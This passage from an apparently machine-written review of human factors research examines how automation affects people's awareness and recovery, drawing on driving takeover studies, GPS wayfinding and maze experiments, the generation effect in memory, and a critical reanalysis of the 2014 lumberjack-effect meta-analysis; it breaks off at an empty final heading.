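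Another way to remove this delay is to ask drivers to report hazards instead of responding to them. Greenlee and colleagues, whose experiment Lee and colleagues describe, had drivers press a button on the steering wheel whenever they detected a hazard during a 40-minute drive. Supervisors and manual drivers did not differ significantly overall. This supports the idea that the delay in the other experiment arose mainly between seeing a hazard and deciding to act on it, or in reaching the controls. But the supervisors' performance declined more steeply as the drive went on. They raised more false alarms and became worse at telling hazards from harmless events, a change that would probably not show up in nine-minute drives.

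Brain responses to sounds provide evidence of reduced attention that doesn't depend on where people look or put their hands. In *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving*, Solís-Marcos and colleagues (2017) played tones, occasionally including a different one, to 20 drivers in a simulator. The drivers' brain responses to the tones were weaker under partial automation than in manual driving, even though the drives lasted only about five minutes and people rated the automated ones as less demanding. A study of 30 drivers on real roads also found weaker responses under automation. These results suggest that people take in less of their surroundings when they stop controlling the car, but the tones didn't require braking, so the results don't show how well drivers would respond to a hazard.

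None of the experiments described here fully separates the effect of passivity from the effects of other causes in an actual takeover. That would require comparing manual drivers with supervisors who kept their eyes on the road, their hands on the wheel and a foot near the brake, and who had nothing to lose by acting early.

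## Wayfinding with and without GPS directions

A pedestrian following GPS directions still walks, watches for traffic and turns every corner herself. The phone takes over only the choice of where to turn. Wayfinding experiments can therefore separate choosing a route from physically controlling movement, which is hard to do with drivers because an automated car takes over both.

This arrangement reverses Batch Processing in the target-clearing experiments, where the person chose the order of the targets and the computer cleared them. It also differs somewhat from passive monitoring, since few people who follow directions feel a duty to check them. But the pedestrian has to take over if her phone dies, and how well she manages depends on what she has learned about the area. *Acquisition of spatial knowledge in location aware mobile pedestrian navigation systems*, which reports three user studies,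 points out that people rely on this knowledge when a battery runs down or a positioning signal fails.

### What people can know about a place

Researchers usually distinguish landmark, route and survey knowledge. Some add graph knowledge, which falls between route and survey knowledge. The table uses an invented walk from a station past a fountain to a museum.

| Kind of knowledge | What the walker knows | Typical test |
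|---|---|---|
| Landmark | There was a fountain on the way | Picking out photographs of places she passed |
| Route | Turn left at the fountain | Retracing the walk, or giving the correct turn for a photograph of a junction |
| Graph | Two different streets connect the fountain to the museum | Finding a way round a blocked street |
| Survey | The station is about 400 metres south-west of the museum | Pointing to the station from the museum, or taking a straight shortcut |

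Many experimenters also ask people to draw a sketch map. A map can show the right connections with the wrong distances, so its score depends partly on how the scorer weighs each.

These tests measure what a person still knows after the trip, whereas SAGAT measures what a person knows about the present state of a task. Control-room studies rarely also test what operators have learned by the end of a shift. A person can have one kind of knowledge without the other. For example, a pedestrian watching a dot on her phone may know exactly where she is at every moment but be unable to find her way back.

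### Directions compared with maps

*Navigation Assistance and Spatial Learning* (Nova, 2006) describes an experiment that Münzer presented in 2005, in which 64 people toured a zoo with a handheld computer. Some heard directions, either alone or with added context, others saw their path on the screen, and the rest had only fragments of a map. Afterwards, the participants saw pictures of intersections and had to give the correct direction for each.

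Münzer and colleagues compared computer directions with maps in a study published in 2006. According to *Relationships between Methods for Presenting Information on Navigation Tools*, people who used the navigation tools remembered the intersections less well than people who used maps. Other researchers summarise the results differently, saying that both groups had good route knowledge but that the people with directions lacked survey knowledge. The map users learned more but were less successful at finding their way during the tour, which resembles the lumberjack tradeoff.

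Ishikawa and colleagues (2008), however, found that GPS did not improve performance. They had 66 people walk to six places in a town with a GPS device, with a paper map, or after direct experience of the route. Jarrett (2008), in *Don't ditch your paper maps just yet*, reports that the GPS users made more errors and took longer than the map users. Handheld GPS was fairly new in 2008, and people who now use it every day would probably find their way faster, so the result is poor evidence about present-day wayfinding performance. On the separate question of learning, the GPS users made larger direction errors and drew poorer sketch maps than the people with direct experience, but the study's abstract reports no such difference between GPS users and map users.

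Drivers show a similar pattern. Burnett and Lee (2005), in *The Effect of Vehicle Navigation Systems on the Formation of Cognitive Maps*, found that a navigation system made it easier for drivers to reach the destination but harder to learn the layout, although they call their data preliminary. *Navigation assistance* (2012) compared several ways of displaying directions to high-school students visiting a university campus for the first time, and describes a tradeoff between helping people find their way and helping them learn the layout.

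Comparing GPS users with paper-map users can't establish that people learn less because the device chooses the route for them, since a paper map also shows the layout. Someone who has studied a map of the zoo may know that the elephants are north of the penguins without having learned it from the walk, so map users' better survey knowledge could come from the map rather than from planning. Ishikawa's direct-experience group avoids this problem because it had no map, but its members had already been along the route once, and the GPS users had not.

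*Relationships between Methods for Presenting Information on Navigation Tools* also reports an experiment that tested scene recognition, a measure less open to this objection. People with a tool that displayed a route to the goal were worse at recognising scenes from the walk than people with a paper map that showed no route. A map doesn't show what the streets look like, so the map users must have learned the scenes by looking at them. They may have looked because they were planning their route, or because they had to keep checking the map against the street.

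### Keeping the walker involved

Parush, Ahuvia and Erev (2007), in *Degradation in Spatial Knowledge Acquisition When Using Automatic Navigation Systems*, tried to reduce the loss of spatial knowledge without taking the navigation aid away. Participants found their way around a virtual building. Some could always see their position, while others saw it only when they asked. The experimenters also gave occasional quizzes on orientation. People learned the building better when they had to ask for their position and answer quizzes.

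Requesting a position takes little effort, but it gives the walker a reason to estimate where she is before she looks. The effect of the quizzes is harder to interpret. They may have made people think about the layout, as Parush and colleagues intended, but they also gave people practice at answering spatial questions and a hint that more would follow.

Van Asselen and colleagues (2006) walked people through a building and told only half of them that they would be tested on the route. Those who knew about the test made fewer mistakes when they retraced the route and drew it more accurately on a plan, but the two groups recognised landmarks equally well. GPS users who expect to have their phones next time also have little reason to memorise the route, so they may learn less partly because they don't try to.

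### Separating walking from choosing

Elizabeth Chrastil and William Warren, at Brown University, ran two experiments that separated the components of active exploration. Participants wore a headset that showed an 11-by-12-metre hedge maze, with eight objects, such as a sink and a bookcase, hidden at the ends of side corridors. They had ten minutes to learn where the objects were. Some walked and chose their own path. The experimenters led others by the arm along the exact path of a free walker, so both saw the same parts of the maze and took the same steps. Other groups sat and explored by video, either choosing their turns with a keyboard or watching a replay of a free walker's path.

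Chrastil and Warren (2013) reported the experiment on survey knowledge in *Active and Passive Spatial Learning in Human Navigation: Acquisition of Survey Knowledge*. It had 112 participants and added two groups in wheelchairs, who felt their bodies move but didn't walk. In the test, participants stood at one object, the maze vanished, and they walked straight towards where another object had been. The table gives the average error in their starting direction, calculated from the paper's figures for eight pairs of objects. Guessing would produce an average error of 90 degrees.

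| How they explored | Chose their own path | Followed a set path |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | 71° | 68° |
| Wheelchair | 75° | 75° |
| Video | 84° | 78° |

Choosing the path did not help at all. Walking did, compared with video (p = 0.046), though everyone's survey knowledge was poor.

In the experiment on graph knowledge, Chrastil and Warren (2015) left the maze in place and gave people 30 seconds to walk through the corridors to a named object. Red blocks replaced the objects, so nobody could find the target by sight. In 40% of the trials, a barrier blocked one of the shortest routes. This time, people who had chosen their path reached the right object more often than people who had been guided (p = 0.044). Among the first 16 people in each group, the free walkers succeeded on 61% of trials and the guided walkers on 46%. In the two video groups, the figures were 48% and 38%. Walking instead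 of watching a video made no significant difference.

The advantage was clearest when a barrier forced walkers to find a detour. On most successful trials, walkers also took a route they had never used, so they had learned how the corridors connected and weren't just repeating a sequence of turns.

The evidence for the effect of choosing is weaker than the p-value suggests. The effect was not significant with 64 participants (p = 0.10). Chrastil and Warren then added 32 people to the two walking groups and tested again. As they acknowledge, adding participants after seeing a promising result raises the chance of a false positive. They had also enlarged the 2013 sample after an early look at the data. They suggest that choosing may help only people who are also walking, because the difference between the video groups was not significant. But the video groups were half the size of the walking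 groups, and the test of whether choosing helped walkers more than video viewers was not significant either (p = 0.60).

The sketch maps are another reason for caution, because the results conflict. People who had chosen their path drew better maps in the 2015 study, but guided people drew better ones in the 2013 study, which used the same maze and the same ten minutes of exploring. The guided groups in 2013 also happened to score higher on a separate test of spatial ability, which may explain their better maps.

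If the two main findings hold, a pedestrian following GPS directions, who walks but doesn't choose the route, should become worse at finding detours but keep whatever survey knowledge walking gives her. Field studies more often report the opposite, with fair route knowledge and poor survey knowledge. The most likely reason is that the comparison groups had seen a map or had already been along the route. Another possible reason is that a maze the size of a large room is a poor model of a town. Either way, the survey losses in the field studies are weak evidence that giving up the choice of route harms survey knowledge.

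Choosing one's own way doesn't guarantee survey knowledge either. Moeser (1988) found that nurses still lacked it after two years in a complicated hospital building, presumably because they kept to a few familiar routes.

### When watchers learn as much

Several earlier experiments found no benefit from choosing the route. Wilson and colleagues (1997) had four groups explore a virtual environment on a desktop computer. The first group decided where to go and pressed the keys themselves. The second decided but gave instructions to partners, who pressed the keys and made up the third group. The fourth only watched. All four groups could point to unseen landmarks better than people who had never seen the environment, and there were no differences among the four. The partners were in much the same position as someone obeying a GPS, and they learned as much as the people instructing them.

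Péruch and colleagues found an advantage for active explorers in 1995, but their watchers saw different environments and unmatched videos. Wilson and Péruch worked together in 2002 to settle the disagreement, and found that people who watched were better at finding their way than the people they had watched. A follow-up in which the same people both explored and watched found no difference.

Participants in the desktop experiments did not walk, and they knew they were supposed to learn the layout, so those who only watched could give it their full attention. Experiments on foot are rarer. Hazen (1982) found that children who explored a playhouse freely were better at reversing routes and finding shortcuts than children whose parents led or carried them. Children who were led did no better than those who were carried, so for these children, too, walking without choosing the route did not help.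 In an experiment with tandem bicycles, however, the rider who steered recognised more landmarks than the rider behind, whichever of them had chosen the route, although the front rider also blocked the other's view.

Differences between people can easily hide effects of this size. Ishikawa and Montello (2006) drove 24 people along two connected routes. About one in six had fairly accurate survey knowledge after a single trip, even though they were passengers who neither steered nor chose the route. Another quarter reached that standard within ten trips, and the rest never did. An experiment with 16 people per group could give a misleading result if one group happened to have two or three more good navigators than the other.

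### Divided attention or lack of choice?

A GPS device chooses the route, and its screen or voice also draws the walker's attention. Suppose a walker follows an arrow past a fountain and later can't say which way she turned there. The passive-processing account is that she saw the fountain but never used it to decide anything. The divided-attention account, which Gardony and colleagues (2013) support, is that she was occupied with the phone and took in little of the street. Both accounts predict poor memory for scenes and turns, so comparing GPS users with unaided walkers can't distinguish the two accounts.

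The comparison between free and guided walkers in the maze better separates the loss of choice from distraction. Both groups saw the same corridors and tried to learn them, and neither had a device to look at, but the guided walkers still did worse at finding their way. If that result is real, losing the choice is enough to reduce learning, even without a screen to distract people. Albert and colleagues (1999) tested distraction instead. Everyone watched a video of a route, so nobody chose where to go, and some people also did a demanding verbal memory task. Those people were worse at remembering the order of the landmarks and the turns that went with them. Distraction is therefore also enough to reduce learning, and a GPS user may be affected by both.

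This rules out the phone as the whole explanation, but it doesn't rule out attention. Chrastil and Warren suggest that choosing may help by directing a person's attention to the features that matter for the route. A guided walker's mind may wander at a junction, while a free walker has to consider where each corridor leads. They also suggest that a person who chooses a turn predicts where it leads and learns from being right or wrong. The generation effect is a third possibility. An experimenter could separate these explanations by stopping guided walkers at each junction and asking them to predict what lies along each corridor. If they then learned as much as free walkers, prediction or attention would explain the benefit of choosing, and a navigation app could help people learn by asking for predictions while still choosing the route.

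The expert-system experiment left the same question open. The maze experimenters at least matched what people saw, but they did not track where people looked within each view.

### Years of following directions

Most of these experiments lasted minutes or hours. To find out whether long-term GPS use weakens people's ability to navigate, one research team estimated the lifetime GPS use of 50 regular drivers and tested them on virtual navigation tasks. The drivers with the most GPS experience had the worst spatial memory when they had to find their own way. The researchers retested 13 of them three years later, and spatial memory had declined more steeply in those who had used GPS more since the first test.

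Bainbridge would expect this pattern, in which a skill fades from lack of use. But people who navigate badly have more reason to use GPS, which would produce the same correlation in the first test. The researchers reported that feeling they had a poor sense of direction was not why the heavier users relied on GPS. This makes the reverse explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, since people can misjudge their own ability or choose GPS for reasons related to that ability, such as disliking the effort of planning.

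The retest is more informative because it followed the same people over time, but one or two unusual cases among 13 could produce the trend. It also doesn't establish which change came first. People whose navigation worsens for other reasons, such as age or illness, may use GPS more as a result. A meta-analysis of many such studies estimates the correlation more precisely but doesn't establish its cause.

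A better test would randomly assign regular GPS users to keep using GPS directions or plan their own routes for several months, then have everyone find their way around an unfamiliar town without a phone. Testing them in their own town as well would show whether they had lost the ability to learn new places or had just learned less about the streets they used every day.

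## Memory experiments and the generation effect

People who chose their own way through the maze may have learned more because of the generation effect, the tendency to remember things better when one has produced them oneself. The evidence for this tendency comes mainly from experiments with word lists. The tendency can explain the effects of automation only if choosing an action resembles producing a word, and if knowing the state of a system resembles remembering a word.

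### Producing a word or reading it

Slamecka and Graf (1978), in *The Generation Effect*, tested the common belief that people learn better by doing. They gave participants a cue word, a rule and the first letter of the answer, because people free to make up their own words might pick ones they found easy to remember. With the rule "synonym" and the card "rapid–f", the participant said "fast". In the reading condition, the card showed "rapid–fast". Everyone said both words aloud, so speaking a word could not explain why one group remembered it better.

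In the first experiment, 24 students at the University of Toronto went through 100 cards and then tried to pick the second word of each pair from sets of three. The students who had produced the words recognised more of them and were more confident about their correct answers. The advantage did not differ significantly among the five rules, which included opposites (long–short) and rhymes (save–cave).

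In four further experiments, the advantage appeared when the same students did both tasks, when they had no warning of a test, and when they had to recall the words instead of recognising them. In the last experiment, students went through 66 rhyming pairs five times. After each round, some of them had to recall the second word of every pair when given the first. They recalled 68% of the words they had produced and 61% of those they had read.

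The third experiment is the most relevant to automation. Producing a word improved students' recognition of that word but not of the cue beside it, although they needed the cue to produce the word. In a control room, the gauge readings are like the cue, and the operator's action is like the word. An operator who opens a valve because the level has dropped to two metres should therefore remember the valve opening better than someone who watched a computer open it, but she would not necessarily remember the level any better. The last experiment was less clear because its recall test could not establish whether producing a word helped memory for that word more than memory for the cue.

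### When the advantage shrinks, vanishes or reverses

*Theories of the generation effect and the impact of generation constraint* (McCurdy, Viechtbauer and colleagues, 2020) is a meta-analysis of 126 articles. It covers memory for items, as an earlier meta-analysis by Bertsch and colleagues (2007) did, and adds memory for details such as an item's location or colour. The table gives the average percentage that people remembered.

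| Condition | Read | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 48% | 58% |
| Same people read and generate | 46% | 60% |
| Separate groups read and generate | 50% | 57% |
| Words | 47% | 60% |
| Numbers | 39% | 60% |
| Meaningless letter strings | 44% | 44% |
| Visual details, such as the colour of the type | 59% | 54% |
| Test straight afterwards | 48% | 58% |
| Test more than a day later | 44% | 61% |

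Small experiments tended to show larger effects, which may mean that some weak results were never published. Even so, the estimated advantage for a very large experiment was eight percentage points.

The advantage of generating words over reading them is about half as large when separate groups do each task. Hirshman and Bjork (1988) argued that experiments in which the same people do both exaggerate the effect. People may pay more attention to the words they have to produce, and recalling those words may interfere with recalling the ones they read. A person who watches automation for a whole session resembles someone who only reads, so the smaller advantage of seven points is probably the better guide.

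Even that advantage can disappear when people have to write down everything they remember from a list. Matuschak's *Generation effect* quotes a passage from the research literature reporting that people who generated a whole list often recall no more of it than people who read it, and sometimes less. According to the passage, this happens because generating items disrupts memory for their order. An operator taking over a plant may need to know the order in which alarms sounded or valves closed. If the word-list finding applies here, someone who was watching could remember that order better than the person who was making the decisions.

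The material also has to mean something to the person. Gardiner and Hampton (1985) found the generation effect for familiar compounds such as "cheesecake" but not for unfamiliar ones such as "cheese ketchup", and concluded that the item must form an integrated unit. For an experienced air traffic controller, a standard way of sending one aircraft behind another may be such a unit, whereas a student who learned a task that morning has few. Experts might then lose more of the memory benefit than novices when a computer makes the choices, but this is only a guess.

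Results for arithmetic are mixed. The generation advantage in the table is largest for numbers, but Bjork, deWinstanley and Storm (2007) cite experiments by McNamara and Healy in which arithmetic problems produced no advantage without retrieval strategies.

Making the task harder doesn't seem to increase the generation effect, which was about 17 percentage points for hard tasks and 18 for easy ones in the studies that varied difficulty. Freedom to choose the answer matters more. People remembered 64% of their answers when they had few constraints, such as a cue word alone, and 53% when they also had a rule and part of the answer. This difference appeared when people had to recall their answers, but not when they only had to recognise them. By analogy, working out a route should help people recall it more than picking one of three routes on a screen.

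### From word lists to automation

The argument that carries the effect over to automation has four steps:

1. Choosing an action is a form of generating.
2. People remember what they generate better than what someone else gives them.
3. Awareness of a system rests on this kind of memory.
4. So a person who stops choosing becomes less aware of the system.

The resemblance in step 1 is loose. A student who completes "rapid–f" retrieves a word she already knows, while a driver choosing between a freeway and a highway weighs fuel against time. Weighing options may be a richer form of generation and have a larger effect on memory, but the pooled analysis can't establish this. McCurdy and colleagues excluded studies in which people generated physical actions.

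Step 1 also concerns a person's thinking, which the level of automation doesn't fully determine. Someone who works out an answer before looking at the computer's has generated one, even if the computer then acts alone.

Step 2 has good support, subject to the limits above. In particular, the benefit may not extend to the information that led to the choice.

Step 3 is the weakest. The words on a list stay the same, but the level in a tank changes, so an operator who clearly remembers the level from ten minutes ago may be wrong about the level now. An operator who has set a valve eight times may even find it harder to say which setting is current, because she can confuse it with the earlier ones. Operators can also usually look at the display, so SAGAT, which hides it, may exaggerate the benefit of generating. That benefit is greatest after a delay of more than a day, which is little help to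 someone who has to take over immediately.

Remembering one's own decisions should matter more in systems where those decisions continue to determine the system's state. An aircraft cleared to 33,000 feet normally stays at that altitude until the controller clears it to another, so a controller who remembers the clearance knows the aircraft's altitude. By contrast, an operator who remembers his valve setting may still not know the level in the tank if the supply line is clogged.

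Willems and Truitt's controllers scored 6 to 12 percentage points higher on memory when they were in charge than when they were monitoring. This advantage is about the size of the generation effect, but the match may be a coincidence, because the controllers also said the callsigns aloud when they were in charge. Slamecka and Graf had removed this difference between conditions from their experiments.

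Memory could also help people keep track of reasons. Hirshman and Bjork found that no single mechanism could explain the results across different recall tests. In their two-factor account, generating an item strengthens memory for both the item and its connection to the cue. Suppose a driver rejects the freeway because it uses too much fuel. The fuel figure is the cue, and a perception question asks for it. A comprehension question asks how the figure affects the choice. Generating the choice should strengthen memory for that connection.

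The navigation experiment with the failing expert system may be the best evidence for the memory argument. Automation harmed comprehension but apparently not perception, which fits the argument. But the same result could occur without any memory advantage, because a person who never compared the fuel figure with the limit has no conclusion to remember.

Even if the first three steps held, step 4 would follow only if nothing else changed. But when a computer does the choosing, the person also has more time to look. In the target-clearing experiment, that extra time may have outweighed any memory loss from not generating the choices.

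### Learned inaction

Another explanation is that people who repeatedly see a display while a computer responds to it may learn to do nothing when it appears. They could then look at a faulty gauge, understand it and still be slow to act.

Farrell and Lewandowsky (2000) developed a computational account of this kind in *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*. A connectionist model is a network of simple units whose connections grow stronger or weaker with experience. Their model reproduced the decline in monitoring under automation, the effects of variable reliability and task complexity, and the benefit of temporarily returning control to the person.

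A toy learning rule, much simpler than a network, shows which of these results are easy to produce. Let p be a person's tendency to respond to a fault. After each fault, p changes as follows:

new p = p + 0.1(r − p)

The value of r is 1 if she has to handle the fault herself and 0 if the computer handles it. The rate of 0.1 is arbitrary. In the 1993 gauge experiment, each ten-minute block had 16 faults. If the computer misses two in every block, p settles near 2/16, or 0.13. If she then works by hand for one block and has to handle all 16, p rises to about 0.84. The rule therefore produces both the decline in monitoring and the benefit of returning control.

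The network does not produce the effect of variable reliability. In the long run, the average value of p depends only on the share of faults left to the person. That share was the same on average in the constant and variable groups, yet the variable group detected far more of the computer's misses. A running average cannot explain this difference, so a learning account needs something more, such as faster learning after a surprise. Variable reliability is therefore a harder test of the network than the other results.

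Still, reproducing known results doesn't show that people learn the way the network does, because other explanations predict some of the same results. For example, a person who deliberately estimates the computer's reliability would also check more often after a period in which she saw every fault.

### Which explanation fits which result?

Another explanation, which Young and Stanton propose in *Attention and automation*, is that attentional capacity itself shrinks when workload falls, so a person with little to do has less attention available than when she is busy. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

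| Explanation | What the monitor lacks | When the problem should disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Generation effect | Memory for choices and the reasons behind them | When she works out her own answer before seeing the computer's |
| Reduced looking | Current information | When she checks the displays as often as someone in control |
| Lost feedback | Evidence of how the system responds to her actions | When the fault does not change how the system responds |
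| Poorer skill | Practice | When everyone has had equal practice |
| Learned inaction | The habit of responding | After a short period of manual work |
| Shrinking attention | Attentional capacity | When she has more to do |

Reduced looking fits the gauge experiments well. It also fits the wider range of studies covered by *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which finds complacency when manual tasks compete with the automated task for attention. But it does not easily explain the tracking experiments, in which the people monitoring had only one display to watch.

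In the recent experiment on hazard perception, supervisors of an automated car looked at pedestrians as early as drivers did but braked later. Poorer skill explains little of this delay, because the supervisors also drove regularly. The generation effect explains little of it either, because the pedestrian had only just appeared and the supervisors had no earlier decision to remember. Learned inaction fits better, although the supervisors' instructions had also given them a reason to wait.

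Lost feedback and poorer skill together explain more of the tracking experiments' results than memory does, because the fault changed how the cursor responded and earlier steering improved later monitoring. Poorer skill also explains the weaker control of oxygen in the life-support experiment.

The results fit less well with the idea that attention shrinks. People who had only the gauges to watch detected faults very efficiently, and drivers in military convoys found more roadside targets when the vehicle drove itself. The weaker brain responses to tones under partial automation fit the idea better, but drivers could also have been ignoring the tones while they attended to something else.

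The generation effect fits best with tasks in which people decide slowly, can see everything they need, and then have to use their conclusions, as in the navigation experiment. The borderline benefit of choosing one's own path in the maze is also consistent with the effect, but attention or practice could have produced either result.

Memory and skill are also harder to separate than the table suggests. *A Generation Advantage for Multiplication Skill and Nonword Vocabulary Acquisition* studied people learning to multiply and people learning invented words for common things. It explains the advantage of generating answers by the mental procedures people use. If that is right, producing an answer is a form of practice, and part of the generation effect may come from skill.

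### An experiment that could decide

No published experiment seems to have varied who generated the actions in an automated task while keeping what people saw the same, and measured both memory and recovery in the same people. The navigation experiment did not equalise practice, the target-clearing experiment measured awareness and recovery in separate trials, and nobody in the maze experiments had to take over from a machine.

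A better test could use a simulated plant with several tanks, where each decision takes perhaps half a minute. Everyone would first get the same manual training and then join one of four groups:

- Choosers decide on each action, and the computer carries it out.
- Watchers see a replay of a chooser's session.
- Predictors see the same replay, but have to say what they would do before each action appears.
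- Followers carry out the chooser's actions by hand, on instruction.

An eye tracker would show whether the groups looked at the same readings. At the end, the experimenter would blank the screen and ask participants about past actions, the reasons for them and the present state of the tanks. The computer would then openly hand over control, with half of each group taking over the plant they had been following and the other half taking over an unfamiliar plant in an equally difficult state.

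If generating matters, choosers and predictors should remember the actions and reasons better than watchers and followers. They should also recover better, but mainly in the plant they already knew, because their memories would not help in the other one. If they recovered better in both plants, practice at making decisions would be the more likely cause. If followers recovered best, the habit of acting, or practice at carrying out the actions, would matter more than choosing. If choosers remembered more but recovered no better than watchers, step 3 of the argument would fail, at least for this kind of plant.

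A further test of step 3 would compare two versions of the plant, one where tanks stay at the level the operator set and one where they keep drifting. The generation effect should help people know the plant's current state much more in the first version than in the second.

The experiment would need about 130 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a generation effect of seven points, if scores had a standard deviation of 20 points.

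## The pooled analysis of eighteen automation experiments

Most experiments on automation are too small to settle much on their own, and their results conflict. Comprehension under full automation was the poorest in the navigation experiment but among the best in the target-clearing experiment. A 2014 meta-analysis in the journal *Human Factors* pooled 18 experiments, including these two, to look for an overall pattern.

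Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) call that pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has further to fall. Three of them had carried out the 2014 analysis. Besides the tradeoff in performance, they claim in *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that a higher degree of automation (DOA) reduces workload while the automation works, and that performance suffers after a failure because people have lost situation awareness.

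The pooled figures are good evidence that automation improves performance while it works. The evidence of harm after a failure comes from nine experiments, and the analysts' claim about where that harm begins is based on two.

### From significant differences to ranks

The analysts searched for studies from 1990 onward and kept experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. Within each experiment, they ranked the arrangements from least to most automated, with manual control lowest. They then ranked the arrangements by their results, treating two as tied unless the original experimenters had found a statistically significant difference between them.

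Kendall's tau measures how well two such rankings agree. It runs from −1, where the rankings are opposite, to +1, where they are the same. To calculate it, one goes through every pair of arrangements in an experiment:

tau = (C − D)/√(P × Q)

C is the number of pairs in which the more automated arrangement ranks higher on the result, and D is the number in which it ranks lower. P is the number of pairs that differ in automation, and Q is the number that differ in the result.

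Suppose a decision aid comes in versions with low, medium and high automation. People do significantly better with the high version than with the other two, which don't differ significantly from each other. Ranked from worst to best, the low and medium versions each get 1.5, the average of ranks 1 and 2, and the high version gets 3. All three pairs of versions differ in automation, but only two pairs differ in the result, and in both the more automated version did better. Tau is therefore 2/√(3 × 2), or 0.82.

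Tau reflects the pattern of significant differences but not their size. It would be 0.82 whether the high version saved people one second or one minute. A larger experiment with the same aids might also detect a small difference between the low and medium versions, which would raise tau to 1. If an experiment has two degrees of automation, tau can only be −1, 0 or +1, so any significant difference produces the most extreme value possible.

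The analysts then averaged the taus, weighting each experiment equally regardless of sample size, and tested whether the average differed from zero in the direction they had predicted.

The analysts used ranks for practical reasons. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so a conventional meta-analysis would have had to leave many of them out. Estimating an effect size from an overall test of several conditions would also have lost the order of the conditions, which they wanted to study. And there is no scale for measuring how much more automation a recommendation involves than a diagnosis. This last reason justifies ranking the degrees of automation but not the results, since differences in seconds and errors can be measured.

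Scoring results by their significance can distort an average in either direction. In a separate dispute about situation awareness and performance, one research team showed that leaving out nonsignificant effects had inflated the average by 56%. The 2014 analysts avoided that error by counting nonsignificant differences as ties, but they acknowledge that this coarse method may have made them underestimate the trends.

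### The averages

The last column of the table gives each p-value as recalculated from the published t statistic and the number of experiments. A negative figure for workload means people felt they had less to do as automation increased.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Published p | Recalculated p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 | 0.03 |
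| Performance on a second task while the automation works | 8 | +0.29 | 0.042 | 0.04 |
| Subjective workload | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 | 0.11 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 | 0.05 |

The most consistent result is that routine performance improved with more automation. Twelve of the 16 experiments had a positive tau, three had zero and one had a negative tau. The drawbacks were less consistent. Return-to-manual performance got worse with more automation in five of nine experiments, and situation awareness in five of 11. Three experiments also measured a second task after the automation had stopped, and all three had a tau of zero.

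The published p-value for workload appears to be a mistake. The t statistic is −1.284, which with 12 experiments gives a p-value of about 0.11. The t statistic also falls short of the critical value printed in the same table, −1.363, the threshold for a lenient 10% test. The pooled data as published therefore don't establish that more automation reduces workload.

All these tests are one-tailed, so they count only differences in the predicted direction. That is defensible because the analysts had predicted a direction, but two-tailed tests would double the p-values, and only the one for routine performance would stay below 0.05.

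The tests also treat the experiments as independent, but many are closely related. Of the nine that measured return-to-manual performance, Endsley co-wrote three, and at least three others used much the same simulated life-support system. If a quirk of that simulator makes recovery look bad, it affects several of the nine results.

### Which failures the analysis covers

The return-to-manual average includes only complete breakdowns, after which people had to do the whole task by hand, so it leaves out failure detection. When people followed wrong advice or missed something the automation should have reported, the analysts counted this as a sign of poor situation awareness and pooled it with SAGAT scores and questionnaires.

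This makes the situation awareness average hard to interpret. A person who follows a wrong diagnosis may have lost track of the system, or may know its state but trust the computer more than herself. The supposed link between poor awareness and poor performance after a failure is also partly circular, because some of the evidence for poor awareness is poor performance when the automation failed.

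The pooled table omits some of the clearest evidence of harm. Wrong advice did harm in both the icing and the command-and-control experiments, but neither experiment has an entry for situation awareness or return to manual control. The lumberjack tradeoff might look stronger if the table had a separate column for wrong advice.

### Is there a boundary between informing and choosing?

The analysts also looked at whether training, the participants' expertise, the number of tasks or the design of the displays made the tradeoff stronger. They found no clear effect of any of these, but they had too few experiments to rule one out.

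One factor that did seem to matter was whether the degree of automation crossed from acquiring or analysing information to selecting or carrying out an action, as it did in six experiments. For these six, the analysts report an average tau of +0.68 for routine performance, compared with +0.51 overall, and −0.90 for return-to-manual performance, compared with −0.34 overall. They concluded that people become much more vulnerable to a failure once the automation takes over some of the choosing, and they cite the generation effect as an explanation.

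The figure for routine performance holds up. The six entries in the analysts' own table actually average +0.74, slightly more than they claim.

The −0.90, by contrast, comes from only two of the six experiments, because the others did not measure return-to-manual performance. Both were from the Berlin laboratory, and two of the four analysts had co-written both. The sleep-loss experiment compared two aids, so it could score only −1, 0 or +1, and it scored −1 on borderline evidence. The first life-support experiment scored −0.82 for a difference that its own paper called weak.

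Neither experiment shows that the harm begins at the proposed boundary. The sleep-loss experiment compared an aid that only diagnosed faults with one that also chose and carried out the repair, so the harm could have begun with either added step. The first life-support experiment included an aid that chose actions without carrying them out, and the harm appeared only when the aid carried them out too. That result is at least as consistent with missing practice as with the generation effect.

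The Berlin experiments also account for much of the overall return-to-manual result. The other seven experiments average −0.17, with a one-tailed p-value of about 0.14. The two Berlin results are among the three most negative, and removing such results would weaken any negative average, so this doesn't show that the performance loss isn't real. But the pooled evidence for the loss depends heavily on one laboratory and one simulator.

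The experiments on icing and on command and control give the boundary better support, because wrong advice did the most harm when the aid recommended an action or decision. Other evidence suggests a different boundary. In Sethumadhavan's air traffic experiment, the harm began with automation that only analysed information and chose nothing. In the experiment by Bowden and colleagues, people missed a failure more often after losing an aid that only highlighted conflicts than after losing one that resolved them.

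### Does each step towards full automation have a cost?

Endsley and Kiris had suggested that medium levels of automation might help people while keeping them sufficiently involved. The 2014 analysis casts doubt on this, arguing that each increase in automation seems to add to the risk of a poor return to manual control, so no level provides the benefits without added risk. If recovery is a serious concern, the analysis recommends keeping people at least partly involved in both choosing and carrying out actions.

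A negative average tau doesn't mean that each increase in automation adds risk. If people recover equally well after losing the low or medium version of the decision aid but worse after losing the high one, tau is −0.82. A designer could still gain the benefits of the medium version with no detectable loss in recovery. The analysts describe this possibility when they set out their hypothesis, and they concede that they can't tell from ranks whether the tradeoff is linear.

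A designer also needs to know the size of the gains and losses. Suppose a higher degree of automation saves two seconds on each fault when it works and costs 30 extra seconds when it fails (invented figures). If it fails on a share q of the faults, it saves time overall when

2(1 − q) > 30q

which means when q is below 1 in 16. If the cost of a failure were only six seconds, the automation could fail on up to a quarter of the faults and still save time. Both cases could produce the same taus. Delay may also be a poor measure of harm, since 30 seconds during an emergency can cost far more than the same 30 seconds spread over a quiet shift.

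### A possible reversed sign

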